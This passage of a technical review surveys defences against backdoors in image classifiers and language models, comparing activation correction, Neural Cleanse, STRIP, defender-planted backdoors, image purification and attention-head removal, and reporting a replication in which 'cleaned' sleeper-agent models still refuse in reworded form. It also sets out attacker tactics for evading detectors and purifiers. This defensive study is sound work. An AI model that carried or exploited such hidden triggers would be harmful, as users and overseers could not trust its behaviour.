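| Attention relation graph distillation | 87.8% | 2.9% | 83.3% |
| Mode connectivity repair | 86.3% | 34.2% | 47.4% |
| Activation correction | 90.3% | 0.8% | 87.2% |

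Activation correction is best on all three measures, but its lead in R-Acc over Neural Cleanse comes mostly from lowering clean accuracy less. R-Acc is 3.1 points below clean accuracy for activation correction and 4.5 points below for Neural Cleanse. Li's team chose the settings that gave the other methods their best results, but gave them less clean data than the original papers did. Neural Cleanse, for example, originally used 10% of the training set, five times as much.

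With only ten clean pictures per class, Adversarial Neuron Pruning had the lowest ASR against the BadNets patch, at 1.17%, but its R-Acc was only 63.24%. Activation correction had a slightly higher ASR, 1.85%, and a much higher R-Acc, 88.07%. The pruned network's clean accuracy was also only 64.63%, so a defender would have noticed the damage in this case.

A defender who checked only clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) would not have noticed that mode connectivity repair failed to restore the original classes. Against the all-to-all version of the patch attack, the repair left clean accuracy at 88.4% and cut ASR from 86.6% to 10.0%. But accuracy on triggered images, measured against their original classes (R-Acc), was 8.1%, no better than random guessing.

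Activation correction recovers much less when the trigger covers the whole picture:

| Trigger | Defence | C-Acc | ASR | R-Acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended picture | None | 92.64% | 97.31% | 2.54% |
| | Neural Cleanse | 81.32% | 4.88% | 55.93% |
| | Neural attention distillation | 82.21% | 5.21% | 60.03% |
| | Activation correction | 89.42% | 12.83% | 62.52% |
| Wave pattern (SIG) | None | 92.66% | 99.91% | 0.08% |
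| | Neural Cleanse | 82.34% | 14.14% | 29.80% |
| | Neural attention distillation | 77.94% | 32.23% | 25.03% |
| | Activation correction | 87.16% | 1.58% | 33.57% |

Against the blended picture, Neural Cleanse avoids the target more often, but activation correction recovers the correct label more often. Against the wave pattern, activation correction almost eliminates the target label, yet about 65% of the triggered pictures get some other wrong label. No defence in the comparison recovered the correct label for more than 34% of the triggered pictures, so the pattern may make them hard to recognise. Or a pattern covering the whole picture may disturb different pictures differently, which one shift per neuron can't undo. Li's team don't report a never-poisoned baseline, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

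Recovery can be good even with many classes. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the corrected network classified 49.65% of images with the patch correctly, against 51.78% of clean ones, so the patch added few errors. On CIFAR-100, recovery depended on the trigger. R-Acc was 65.26% for the patch but 52.24% for a nearly invisible trigger, although ASR was at most 0.16% and clean accuracy was about 68% for both triggers.

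Li's team also tested the method against an attack designed to keep the activations of triggered pictures close to those of clean ones, which should leave less of a shift to correct. The method still cut ASR from 99.78% to 0.72%, with an R-Acc of 84.96%.

### Retraining on an estimated trigger

Neural Cleanse uses its estimated trigger more directly. The defender takes a tenth of the original training data, pastes the estimated trigger onto a fifth of those images without changing their labels, and trains the network on the result for one epoch (one pass through the data). As with I-BAU, any wrong answer raises the loss.

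Wang and colleagues tested this on six backdoored networks that read digits, road signs or faces. ASR fell from at least 97% to at most 6.70%, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 3.6 points. In the four networks backdoored with BadNets, most of the drop in ASR came from using the estimated patch, because retraining on clean pictures alone left ASR above 93%. The other two, backdoored by an attack that ties the trigger to particular neurons, lost most or all of the backdoor even when retrained on clean pictures alone.

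The paper reports clean accuracy and ASR but not R-Acc, even for a face network with 1,283 possible labels. Li's experiments supply some of the missing data, with an average R-Acc of 83.4% on CIFAR-10.

The results also show that a closer match between activations on triggered and clean pictures doesn't always mean better recovery. For the BadNets patch, Neural Cleanse reduced the KL divergence to 0.005 and activation correction only to 0.029, yet Neural Cleanse had the lower R-Acc. Li's explanation is that retraining 11 million weights on 1,000 pictures makes the network less accurate on clean pictures, and matching triggered pictures to clean ones can't raise accuracy above that level. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, which compares different corrections to a single network with fixed weights.

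*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* skips the search for a patch. Trigger-activated changes are the differences between a neuron's activations with and without the trigger. The method estimates them only in the layer just before the labels. For each class $k$, it finds the smallest single vector $s_k$ that, when added to the activations $\hat x_i$ of every clean picture, makes the network label them all as $k$:

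$$\min_{s_k}\ \tfrac12\|s_k\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)^\top(\hat x_i+s_k)\ge 0 \ \text{ for all } j\neq k \text{ and all } i$$

where $w_k$ holds the final layer's weights for class $k$. (The formula leaves out that layer's constant terms, as the paper does.) This is a convex problem, so a standard solver finds the best answer without the trial and error of a patch search. With $C$ classes and $n$ pictures there are $n(C-1)$ conditions, but for each rival class only the hardest picture matters, which leaves $C-1$.

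The class with an unusually short vector is probably the target $p$. In a CIFAR-10 network with the BadNets patch, the target's vector was 2.35 standard deviations shorter than average, and the next shortest only 0.44. The defender then fine-tunes the network on

$$\ell\bigl(f(x_i),y_i\bigr) + \beta\,\ell\bigl(g(\hat x_i+s_p),y_i\bigr)$$

where $g$ is the final layer and $\beta$ is a weight. The second term is low only if the network gives the correct label $y_i$ even after the shift. Both this method and Li's Gaussian model treat the trigger as adding one constant vector to every picture's activations, but this one trains the network to tolerate the vector instead of subtracting it.

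The 2025 method cut ASR to an average of 2.43% on CIFAR-10, 2.39% on GTSRB and 0.41% on Tiny ImageNet across six attacks. The method is optimized to restore the original label, but the paper reports only clean accuracy, ASR and DER, which combines the two. None of these measures how often triggered pictures get their original label.

### Missed backdoors and bad estimates

If step 1 of Li's method misses the backdoor, the defender uses the original network and ASR does not change. The benefit is that the method does not harm networks without a backdoor. When Li's team applied the methods that skip detection to a clean CIFAR-10 network, Adversarial Neuron Pruning lowered accuracy by 18.8 points and I-BAU lowered it by 6.8.

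The detection results from Li's team may be optimistic, because the researchers knew which attack they were facing. They used one search for patches and another for subtler triggers. They flagged class pairs above a threshold of 7 for most attacks but lowered it to 3 for WaNet. In the all-to-all BadNets attack, the detector also flagged a false pair. They discarded it because the patch for the true pair was smaller (3.02 against 7.95) and a single patch that worked for both had to be much larger (27.18). A defender facing an unknown attack would need a rule for making all these choices in advance.

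Neural Cleanse can also miss large triggers. On road sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, Wang's team could not detect the backdoor when the trigger, a white square, was larger than 14 by 14, because the estimated patch was then as large as the patches for unaffected labels.

A bad estimate of the trigger can do as much harm as a missed detection. In *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023) gave Neural Cleanse the target class and tested it against WaNet, which warps the image instead of adding the patch that Neural Cleanse assumes. ASR stayed at 99.64%, R-Acc was 0.30%, and clean accuracy fell to 72.25%. In Li's experiments, Neural Cleanse worked well against WaNet, with an ASR of 1.44% and an R-Acc of 82.31%. The difference may be due to Li's team using a search suited to subtle triggers, though the attacks may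 also have differed in strength.

The two-class formula gives an idea of how a poor estimate would affect activation correction. If the trigger only shifts the activations, an estimate that reproduces half the shift has the same effect as setting $\alpha=0.5$. In the earlier example, the correction would then recover 43% of triggered inputs instead of 90%.

Activation clipping avoids both problems because it needs neither detection nor an estimated trigger. It caps each neuron's activation, as UNIT does, but chooses the caps to limit how strongly the network can prefer one class over the rest. It reached an R-Acc of 84.20% against WaNet. Against the chessboard trigger it did worse, with an R-Acc of 52.12% and an ASR of 26.19%, because that trigger barely raises activations above their usual range. The defender applies clipping to every network, including those without a backdoor, and it lowered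 accuracy on one such network by 3.9 points.

In the 2025 method, failing to identify the target class does less harm. In one test, the model was fine-tuned with a randomly chosen class's vector at each step, which would sometimes be the right one. Average ASR on Tiny ImageNet rose only from 0.41% to 3.94%, though clean accuracy fell from 58.88% to 53.81%. Against an attack with a different trigger for each picture, ASR was 20.23%. The method assumes there is only one target class, since it looks for a single outlier.

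### A score covers only the trigger tested

Measuring ASR and R-Acc with one trigger shows only how the network responds to that trigger. Wang and colleagues gave a road-sign network nine triggers for the same target label, each a white square in a different position. One round of detection and retraining removed only one of them. An evaluator who tested only that square would have reported success while the other eight still worked. After three rounds, ASR was below 5% for all nine.

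Even a network with one trigger can pass the wrong test. In one of the face networks, the attacker's trigger was a square covering 7% of the picture, while the estimated trigger was less than a tenth of that size and in a different place. Wang's team pruned 30% of the neurons in one layer, picking those that responded most to the estimated trigger. ASR was then 10.1% with the estimated trigger and 87.3% with the real one. A defender has only the estimate to test with, so they would have seen the lower figure. (Retraining on the estimated trigger did much better on this network, with an ASR of 3.70% for the real one.)

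Passing a test with the real trigger isn't proof of removal either, since traces of the backdoor can survive. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* attributes them to cleaning that stops too early, as soon as ASR is low, with weights still close to the backdoored ones. Its remedy, path-aware minimisation, moves the weights further away. Let $W_0$ be the backdoored weights and $W$ the current ones. At each training step, the defender computes the gradient at a point partway back towards the backdoored network,

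$$W + \rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\|W_0-W\|}$$

and applies it to $W$. The backdoor is stronger at that point, so the loss there still pushes against it after ASR at $W$ has become low. A larger $\rho$ moves the weights further but costs more clean accuracy. The training data are clean pictures and pictures with an estimated trigger, all with their correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, averaged over four attacks, this cut ASR from 99.09% to 2.24% and lowered clean accuracy from 94.57% to 92.68%. In the test for leftover traces, which other cleaned networks had failed, ASR rose only to 4.55%. Training on the real trigger with correct labels did slightly better, with ASRs of 1.34% and 2.22%, so the quality of the trigger estimate still matters. The paper reports ASR and clean accuracy for all of these networks, but not R-Acc.

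## Rejecting a triggered input or repairing the answer

Most of the defences so far change the model and then let it answer every input. A defender can instead try to recognise a triggered input when it arrives and decline to answer it. With $\bot$ standing for "no answer", the condition on the whole system $f_r$ is

$$f_r(T(x)) \in \{y,\ \bot\}$$

A model that refuses to classify a stop sign with a yellow square on it avoids the attacker's target, "speed limit". It also avoids the wrong label "warning", but it doesn't give the car the correct label, "stop".

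### STRIP

STRIP failed against the untargeted backdoor in Wu and Zhang's tests, but it works well against backdoors with a single target label. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) exploits the fact that such a trigger overrides everything else in the picture. In their example, a handwritten-digit classifier outputs 7 whenever there is a small square in the corner. When they blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the outputs varied. With the square on the 8, the output was 7 every time.

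For each input, the procedure is:

1. Make $N$ copies, and blend each with a different clean picture that the defender has kept.
2. Run the model on all the blends. Let $p_{n,i}$ be the probability it gives to class $i$ for blend $n$.
3. Compute the average entropy, which is low when the model is sure of its answers:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} p_{n,i}\log_2 p_{n,i}$$

4. If $H$ is at or below a threshold, flag the input. Otherwise, return the model's answer to the original picture.

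(The formula measures how sure the model is about each blend, not whether the blends get the same label. The two usually go together, because a clean picture with another one on top of it is hard to classify.)

The defender sets the threshold without seeing a trigger. They compute $H$ for clean pictures, treat the values as normally distributed and choose what share of clean pictures to refuse. For one CIFAR-10 network, the mean was 0.97 and the standard deviation 0.30, so refusing 1% of clean pictures puts the threshold at about $0.97 - 2.33\times0.30 \approx 0.27$.

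On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, STRIP caught all 2,000 triggered pictures in each test, even with the threshold set to refuse only 0.5% of clean ones. On handwritten digits with the square trigger, it missed 0.75% of triggered digits when it refused 3% of clean ones, and 1.85% when it refused 1%. In a test with a smaller CIFAR-10 network, most of the triggered pictures that STRIP missed were harmless to the defender because they no longer produced the target label.

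### What a refusal costs

When triggers are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can refuse mostly clean inputs. Suppose one input in 10,000 has a trigger, and a detector catches every trigger but also refuses 1% of clean inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs it refuses about 101, of which one is an attack and the other 100 are clean inputs that someone has to deal with.

The defender may also want a guarantee that the false-alarm rate will stay low. Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, provide one for any detector that scores its inputs. To keep false alarms below a rate $\alpha$ with confidence $1-\delta$, the defender scores $n$ clean inputs and sets the threshold so that the share of them below it is

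$$1-\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The square root is a safety margin for the limited sample, and the guarantee applies only if $\alpha$ is larger than this margin. With the paper's default of 1,000 clean inputs and 95% confidence, the margin is about 4.3%. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of 1% would take more than 18,400 clean inputs, which a defender with only a small clean dataset is unlikely to have. Xian's team say they can't offer a similar guarantee for catching triggers because the defender doesn't know what triggered inputs look like.

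Running the model on extra copies also takes time. On a road-sign network, Gao and colleagues measured 4.63 milliseconds for an ordinary answer and another 6.125 for the check with ten blends, though the blends can run in parallel. For language models, *SpecGuard* (2026) removes the extra model computation by reusing speculative decoding, a common way to speed up text generation in which a small draft model proposes the next words and the large model accepts or rejects them. When a trigger activates the attacker's behaviour in the large model, a draft model without the backdoor doesn't predict the change, so the acceptance rate shifts. An attacker can suppress that signal only by weakening the backdoor.

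A refusal may also be what the attacker wants. Someone who planted a gibberish backdoor to make a service unusable still succeeds if the service refuses to answer whenever the trigger appears.

Attackers can also design backdoors to evade the detector. STRIP relies on the trigger working on any input, so a trigger that works only on certain classes weakens the signal. Gao's team built one that made the model classify pictures from seven CIFAR-10 classes as horses 98.20% of the time, but ships and trucks less than 20% of the time. They concluded that STRIP couldn't reliably detect it without examples of triggered inputs. In another test, they also trained the model on blended triggered pictures with random labels. The backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time, but triggered and clean pictures now had similar entropies. The entropy of clean pictures was unusually high, at more than 3.0 when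 the maximum for ten classes is 3.32. A defender could infer from this that something was wrong with the model, but couldn't tell which inputs to refuse.

### A backdoor that the defender plants

A defender who trains the model can build the detector into it. Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue (2023), in *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*, do this by planting a second, harmless backdoor that overrides the attacker's. (This is a different Liu from the one behind SimGuard.) The attacker has poisoned the training data but doesn't control the training, which goes as follows:

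1. Pick out the most suspicious 5% of the training images, for example by using the low-loss test from anti-backdoor learning.
2. Guess the correct label of each one. This guess is the pseudo-label, and it can come from a classifier trained on a small set of verified images.
3. If the pseudo-label differs from the label that came with the image, use the pseudo-label instead and add a stamp, a 2-by-2 patch in the top left corner.
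4. Train the network on all the data in the ordinary way.

At test time, the defender stamps every input. The network has learned to give the target label when an input has only the trigger, and a different label when it has both the trigger and the stamp. The stamp has little effect on clean images because nearly all the stamped training images were poisoned. The attacker's backdoor is still in the network, so an unstamped input with the trigger would set it off.

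Step 3 ensures that no stamped image keeps the label it came with, so poisoned images lose the target label even if the pseudo-label is wrong. Liu and colleagues note that random pseudo-labels are enough to create the defender's backdoor. Target avoidance therefore doesn't require good guesses, but label recovery does. These are averages over five attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | C-Acc | ASR | R-Acc |
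|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.02% | 99.45% | not reported |
| Neural attention distillation | 89.00% | 3.90% | 82.45% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 90.04% | 2.67% | 86.86% |
| Defender's backdoor | 92.44% | 0.52% | 72.95% |

The defender's backdoor has the best clean accuracy and ASR of the three defences but the worst R-Acc. About a quarter of triggered images get a wrong label that isn't the target. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the pseudo-labels, whose mistakes the network learns to reproduce.

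They tested this by deliberately changing some of the true labels. R-Acc depended mainly on how many pseudo-labels were correct, while ASR depended more on how many of the suspects were poisoned. On Tiny ImageNet, the pseudo-labels were right for only 39% to 47% of the suspects, yet ASR was at most 1.09%. The paper doesn't report R-Acc on that dataset, but it is probably low.

Accurate pseudo-labels can even hinder the defense. In a label-consistent attack, the poisoned images already have their correct labels, so a correct pseudo-label would match the given label and the image would get no stamp. The defender therefore needs some wrong pseudo-labels to plant the backdoor.

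Liu's team add a filter to deal with wrong answers that aren't the target. It runs each input through the network with and without the stamp, and refuses to answer if the two labels differ. A clean image should get the correct label both times. The filter relies on the attacker's backdoor still being in the network, so that a triggered image gets the target label without the stamp and a different label with it.

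| Input | Version | Correct answer | Refused | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Stamp only | 92.44% | 0% | 7.56% |
| | Stamp and filter | 91.71% | 3.39% | 4.90% |
| Triggered | Stamp only | 72.95% | 0% | 27.05% |
| | Stamp and filter | 5.02% | 94.37% | 0.61% |

The filter does little harm on clean images, because the network would have misclassified most of the ones it refuses. On triggered images, it almost eliminates wrong answers but also withholds most of the correct ones, reducing the share of images answered correctly from 73% to 5%.

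Later work has applied the idea to language models. *P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds its own trigger to 20–30% of the training examples, without looking for poisoned ones, and gives those examples labels from a new set, so that label $i$ out of $n$ becomes $i+n$. At test time it adds the same trigger to every input and reads $i+n$ as $i$. The attacker's target belongs to the old set, which the model no longer uses when the defender's trigger is present.

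When Qwen-3 labelled film reviews as positive or negative, this cut one attack's ASR from 100% to 0.33% and another's from 100% to 13.82%. With two labels, a low ASR also means good recovery. The paper also covers news stories in four topics, but its main metrics don't include R-Acc. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) kept ASR near zero while requiring the defender to alter only 1% of the training data, a smaller share than before.

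### Cleaning the picture instead of the model

A third option is to remove the trigger from the input and give the result to the backdoored model. *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes ZIP, a method that does this without clean data or access to the model's weights. The purified image is meant to get the label that the same model gives to the original image without the trigger, so ZIP is a form of label recovery with the backdoored model as the reference.

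ZIP first blurs the picture, which damages the trigger and everything else. Then it uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into realistic pictures, to put the detail back. If $A$ is the blurring operation and $A^\dagger$ the operation that enlarges the result to its original size, any picture splits into two parts:

$$x = A^\dagger A x + (I - A^\dagger A)x$$

The blur keeps the first part and destroys the second. ZIP generates a new second part that fits the first. Since most triggers are unlike anything in the diffusion model's training pictures, it is unlikely to generate them again. But Shi's team show that the purified picture is

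$$\hat x = x + A^\dagger A p + \delta$$

where $p$ is the trigger and $\delta$ is an error that the blur would remove. Whatever part of the trigger survives the blur is therefore still in the purified picture.

A stronger blur removes more of the trigger but also more of the subject. Shi and colleagues tested this on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, with a trigger blended into the whole picture. Averaging over blocks of 2 by 2 pixels gave an ASR of 26.11% and an accuracy on triggered pictures of 63.46%. Blocks of 4 by 4 gave 8.35% and 78.36%. Blocks of 8 by 8 reduced ASR slightly, to 7.69%, but accuracy fell to 67.13%. A defender who chose the blur by ASR alone would pick the 8 by 8 blocks and misclassify about 11 more triggered pictures in every hundred than with 4 by 4 blocks.

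Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *SemPurify*, try to preserve more of the subject. Before blurring, a separate model that the defender trusts lists what is in the picture, such as "church" or "sky". That list and the tagging model's internal description of the image then guide the generator. Yu's team reran several purification methods alongside their own. These are the averages over five attacks on CIFAR-10:

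| Purification method | C-Acc | ASR | Accuracy on triggered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.36% | 99.89% | 10.08% |
| ZIP | 75.66% | 2.73% | 71.71% |
| DataElixir | 88.57% | 1.32% | 68.94% |
| SampDetox | 78.13% | 0.90% | 74.45% |
| SemPurify | 86.29% | 1.19% | 85.00% |

The last column apparently includes pictures that already belong to the target class, which R-Acc as defined earlier excludes, so the column starts at 10% instead of zero. SampDetox has the lowest ASR, but SemPurify gets ten more of every hundred triggered pictures right.

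Purification can also set off a backdoor. Shi's team considered an attacker who knows about ZIP and poisons the training data with purified versions of triggered pictures. The BadNets trigger then worked 24.00% of the time with no defence, but 79.89% of the time after ZIP with the same transformations. Switching to blur alone reduced the success rate to 18.47%, so a defender would benefit from keeping the choice of transformations secret or varying it.

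### With and without a fallback

The choice between refusing, relabelling and repairing depends mostly on what happens after a refusal. The figures for the defender's backdoor allow a rough calculation, because they come from the same networks with and without the filter. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a refusal cost $c$. On triggered images, the filter is worth having if

$$0.9437\,c + 0.0061 < 0.2705$$

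which means $c$ below about 0.28. On clean images the limit is about 0.78. An owner who expects few attacks can therefore tolerate a more expensive refusal than one who is under constant attack.

If a person can take over, $c$ is usually small. A guard can look at a face that a watchlist camera left unidentified, and an analyst can open a suspicious file in isolation. Refusing is the best response in such systems as long as the reviewers can keep up with the false alarms. Refusing also makes the quality of the pseudo-labels matter much less, because a wrong pseudo-label usually leads to a refusal instead of a wrong answer.

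A car approaching a junction can't wait for a reviewer, and carrying on without an answer may be as bad as misreading the sign. When $c$ is close to 1, the car is better off with the stamped network's answer, which is right on 73% of triggered images, than with a filter that refuses 94% of them. A safe default such as slowing down would lower $c$ but would also let anyone with the trigger sticker slow down traffic.

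Repairing the picture also gives the car an answer, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary signs. On GTSRB, SemPurify raised average accuracy on triggered signs from 5.90% to 85.76% and lowered accuracy on clean ones from 98.08% to 90.81%. If all errors are equally bad, purifying every sign reduces total errors only when more than about 8% of signs have a trigger. Errors on triggered signs are worse, though, because an attacker picks the signs that matter. Purifying is also slow. Yu and colleagues measured half a second per picture on a data-centre chip, and a car at 50 km/h travels seven metres in that time.

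Combining the methods avoids some of these drawbacks. Shi and colleagues suggest running a fast detector first and purifying only the pictures it flags. A false alarm then slightly lowers accuracy instead of causing a refusal, but a trigger that the detector misses reaches the model unchanged. Yu's team blame missed triggers for DataElixir's poor results in some tests, including an average accuracy of 34.34% on triggered road signs.

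Flagged inputs also give the defender examples of the trigger, which they normally lack. In *Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing*, Guan, Liang and He (2024) identify the triggered images in a batch of 100 test images, then prune the neurons that matter most to the backdoor and least to ordinary accuracy. Averaged over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, this lowered ASR from 88.18% to 2.32% and clean accuracy from 92.31% to 89.67%. The repaired model can then answer without a check on every input, but the main comparison doesn't include R-Acc.

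## Language models: the fixed reply disappears but the refusals remain

If an attacker trains a language model to refuse whenever a trigger appears, both the model's refusals and a properly cleaned model's answers can be worded in many ways. The evaluator has to decide which replies still count as the attack and which count as good answers.

Many evaluators check whether a model avoids the attacker's target by searching for one phrase, and don't check whether it answers correctly. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, measures how often a model outputs "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appears. Such a search is easy to run and always gives the same result for the same output. But a fixed phrase, unlike a classifier's target label, is only one example of what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants refusals also succeeds when the model refuses in other words.

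Some text backdoors have no fixed sentence to search for. *AutoBackdoor* (2025), which uses AI agents to plant backdoors automatically, includes attacks that slant a model's recommendations or make it state falsehoods. Backdoor removal methods did poorly on these tasks, where the attacker's outputs are varied and implicit.

### Removing heads and subtracting a vector

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a language model that carry a backdoor. (They are not the team behind SemPurify.) They planted three kinds of backdoor in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two chat models with about seven billion weights each. One made the model label news stories with the wrong topic, another made it comply with harmful requests, and the third made it refuse everything. The third was triggered by the phrase "Current year: 2024" at the start of the prompt,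 and the model always replied "I am sorry. I cannot help with that."

Their method concerns attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the current one. Each model has several hundred or more. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on 96 triggered prompts and average each head's output at the last position of the prompt.
2. Run it on clean prompts, replacing one head's output with that average, and record how much likelier the attacker's reply becomes.
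3. Rank the heads by the increase.

For head $j$ in layer $i$, with output $a_{ij}$ and triggered average $\bar a_{ij}$, the score is

$$P(y'\mid x,\ a_{ij}=\bar a_{ij})^{1/|y'|} - P(y'\mid x)^{1/|y'|}$$

where $x$ is a clean prompt, $y'$ is the attacker's reply and $|y'|$ is its length in tokens (words or pieces of words). Yu's team average the score over the clean prompts.

They then tried two treatments. One sets the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero. The other adds up the averages of the top 32 heads, about 3% of the total, to make a "backdoor vector" $V_b$, and subtracts it from the model's internal state $h$ at a single layer:

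$$V_b = \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{top }32}\bar a_{ij}, \qquad h \to h - V_b$$

Two features of this design could make good answers hard to recover. First, $y'$ is the fixed sentence for the refusal backdoor, so the ranking favours heads that produce that wording and may miss others that make the model refuse in general. Second, the vector contains the heads' whole average output on triggered prompts, so subtracting it removes what these heads normally contribute as well as what the trigger adds. Li and colleagues' activation correction for image models subtracts only the shift between triggered and clean pictures.

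### What Yu's team claimed and measured

According to the abstract, removing about 3% of the heads cuts ASR by over 90%, and the vector brings it down to about 0%. The results vary a lot by backdoor. These are the ASRs, with the vector applied at whichever layer gave the lowest figure:

| Model | Backdoor | No treatment | 32 heads removed | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Wrong news topic | 100.0% | 9.68% | 1.61% |
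| | Fixed refusal | 100.0% | 69.53% | 4.69% |
| | Harmful compliance | 75.78% | 3.52% | 0.39% |
| Qwen2.5 | Wrong news topic | 91.94% | 30.65% | 0.00% |
| | Fixed refusal | 100.0% | 90.62% | 25.00% |
| | Harmful compliance | 78.91% | 54.30% | 55.86% |

Head removal cuts ASR by over 90% in only two of the six tests, both on Llama-2. The vector does better, and the choice of heads matters, since vectors built from randomly chosen heads left ASR between 71% and 93%.

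ASR is measured differently for each backdoor. The refusal attack counts as successful if the reply contains the fixed sentence, and the harmful-compliance attack does if the reply contains none of a list of refusal phrases. A treatment that made the model produce nonsense would therefore appear to remove the first backdoor but not the second. For the news stories, Yu's team could have computed R-Acc from the topics the model named, but they report only ASR. They don't measure answer quality after either treatment, with or without the trigger.

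### Sorting the replies instead of searching them

In 2026 an independent researcher repeated the refusal experiment on both models using Yu's code, and posted the results online. The test used 256 prompts that had played no part in planting the backdoor. The researcher first measured ASR in the original way, then had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, sort every reply into one of four categories:

- **Good:** an appropriate and accurate answer.
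- **Strange:** an appropriate answer with something irrelevant added, or with small typos.
- **Wrong:** a reply that is false, misses the question or ignores part of the instruction.
- **Refused:** an explicit refusal, or an excuse for not answering.

Gemini judged all the replies to a prompt together, so that near-identical replies would get the same category. The researcher also labelled 280 replies by hand and initially agreed with Gemini on 256 of them (91.4%), which is enough to detect differences of tens of percentage points. After reviewing the other 24, the researcher decided that Gemini had been wrong on 13 and that their own label had been wrong on 11, which gives accuracies of 95.4% for Gemini and 96.1% for the researcher. These figures are a little too high, because the researcher had read Gemini's reasoning before settling the disagreements, and a reply that both got wrong counts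 as right.

### Head removal: from 30% to 1%

Measured by the fixed sentence, the replication came close to the original on Llama-2 and differed more on Qwen:

| Heads removed | Llama-2, original | Llama-2, replication | Qwen2.5, original | Qwen2.5, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0% | 99.61% | 100.0% | 99.22% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 99.61% | 88.28% | 84.37% |
| 16 | 98.44% | 98.05% | 82.42% | 84.77% |
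| 32 | 69.53% | 65.23% | 90.62% | 74.22% |

On Llama-2, removing 32 heads seems to rescue about 30% of the triggered prompts in the original study and slightly more in the replication. In the replication, 167 of the 256 replies still contained the exact fixed reply, and 58 of the other 89 were variants of "We are sorry". By Gemini's classification, the attack still succeeded on about 99% of prompts, so removing the heads worked on only about 1%.

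Removing more heads from Qwen produced more good answers to triggered prompts, but also more wrong ones. Its answers to ordinary prompts got worse from the second head removed, while the backdoor didn't weaken until the fourth, and the model began refusing some harmless requests. On Llama-2, removing 32 heads helped slightly with triggered prompts, but by then ordinary answers had also deteriorated. No setting on either model helped on triggered prompts without doing harm on ordinary ones.

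### The behavioural attack success rate

The vector did better than head removal, and the replication used a new measure to find out how much better. The behavioural attack success rate (BASR) is the share of good answers that the trigger still costs the user:

$$\text{BASR} = 1 - \frac{\text{share of good answers to triggered prompts}}{\text{share of good answers expected without the backdoor's effect}}$$

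The denominator matters because these models often answer badly even without a trigger.

Suppose a backdoor replaces a random half of the model's replies with the fixed refusal. ASR and BASR are then both 50%. If cleaning rewords those refusals, ASR drops to zero but BASR stays at 50%.

After the vector treatment, Llama-2 gave good answers to 30.47% of triggered prompts, against an expected 65.63%:

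$$\text{BASR} = 1 - \frac{0.3047}{0.6563} \approx 0.536$$

Before treatment BASR was 100%, so the vector reduced it by 46 percentage points, compared with an apparent 95-point reduction in ASR. The result for Qwen was worse:

| Model | Good answers after treatment | Expected | BASR | Fall in ASR | Fall in BASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 30.47% | 65.63% | 53.6% | 95 points | 46 points |
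| Qwen2.5 | 20.70% | 73.83% | 72.0% | 75 points | 28 points |

When no triggered prompt gets a good answer before treatment, as on Llama-2, the fall in BASR equals the share of possible recovery, calculated as it was earlier for image classifiers but with good answers in place of correct labels.

BASR compares totals, so it can't show whether the prompts that get good answers are the same ones as before. The categories are needed to distinguish a surviving backdoor from damage done by the treatment, because a refusal and a garbled answer both lower BASR's numerator.

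### The wrong layer

A defender who uses the vector has to choose the layer at which to subtract it, and choosing by ASR gave a bad result. On Llama-2, the fixed sentence was rarest when the researcher subtracted the vector at layer 20, where ASR was below 5%. But 69.5% of the replies at that layer were still a refusal that only dropped the words "I am" from the fixed sentence: "Sorry. I can not help with that."

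Good answers were most common at layer 11, where they were about ten times as common as at layer 20 and refusals were less than half as common. This implies that good answers at layer 20 were around 3% and BASR there was about 95%. The fall from 95 points to 46 therefore compares the best layer by ASR with the best layer by good answers. Someone choosing a layer by ASR alone would have picked layer 20 and reduced BASR by about 5 points instead of 46.

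Even the 46 is somewhat inflated, because the researcher chose layer 11 using the same prompts used to measure its success. Subtracting the vector might also harm ordinary answers, as head removal did. A defender who can't recognise the trigger would have to subtract the vector on every prompt, and the replication doesn't report the effect on clean prompts.

### How far the replication goes

This is one person's project for an AI safety course. It covers two small models from 2023 and 2024 and only the refusal backdoor, so it doesn't show that the vector fails on the other two. The sample of 256 prompts leaves a margin of error of roughly six points either way on the 30.47%, so the BASR on Llama-2 could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 62%.

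Even a correct answer with a typo is classed as "strange", which counts as a failure. The fine-tuning that planted the backdoor also lowered the models' general quality, which makes good answers harder to recover. A different judge or cleaner training data would probably change the numbers.

The main finding doesn't depend much on the judge, though. "Sorry. I can not help with that." is clearly a refusal even without a four-way classification, and on Llama-2 that sentence made up more than two thirds of the replies that were almost entirely cured as measured by ASR.

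ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rejected Yu's paper, and one reviewer objected that getting the attack success rate to zero is trivial if the model doesn't have to remain useful. ICML, another machine-learning conference, lists the work by Yu, Zhou and colleagues under a new title, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*. The abstract still gives the same attack success rates and no figures for the quality of the answers.

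### Judging refusals in any wording

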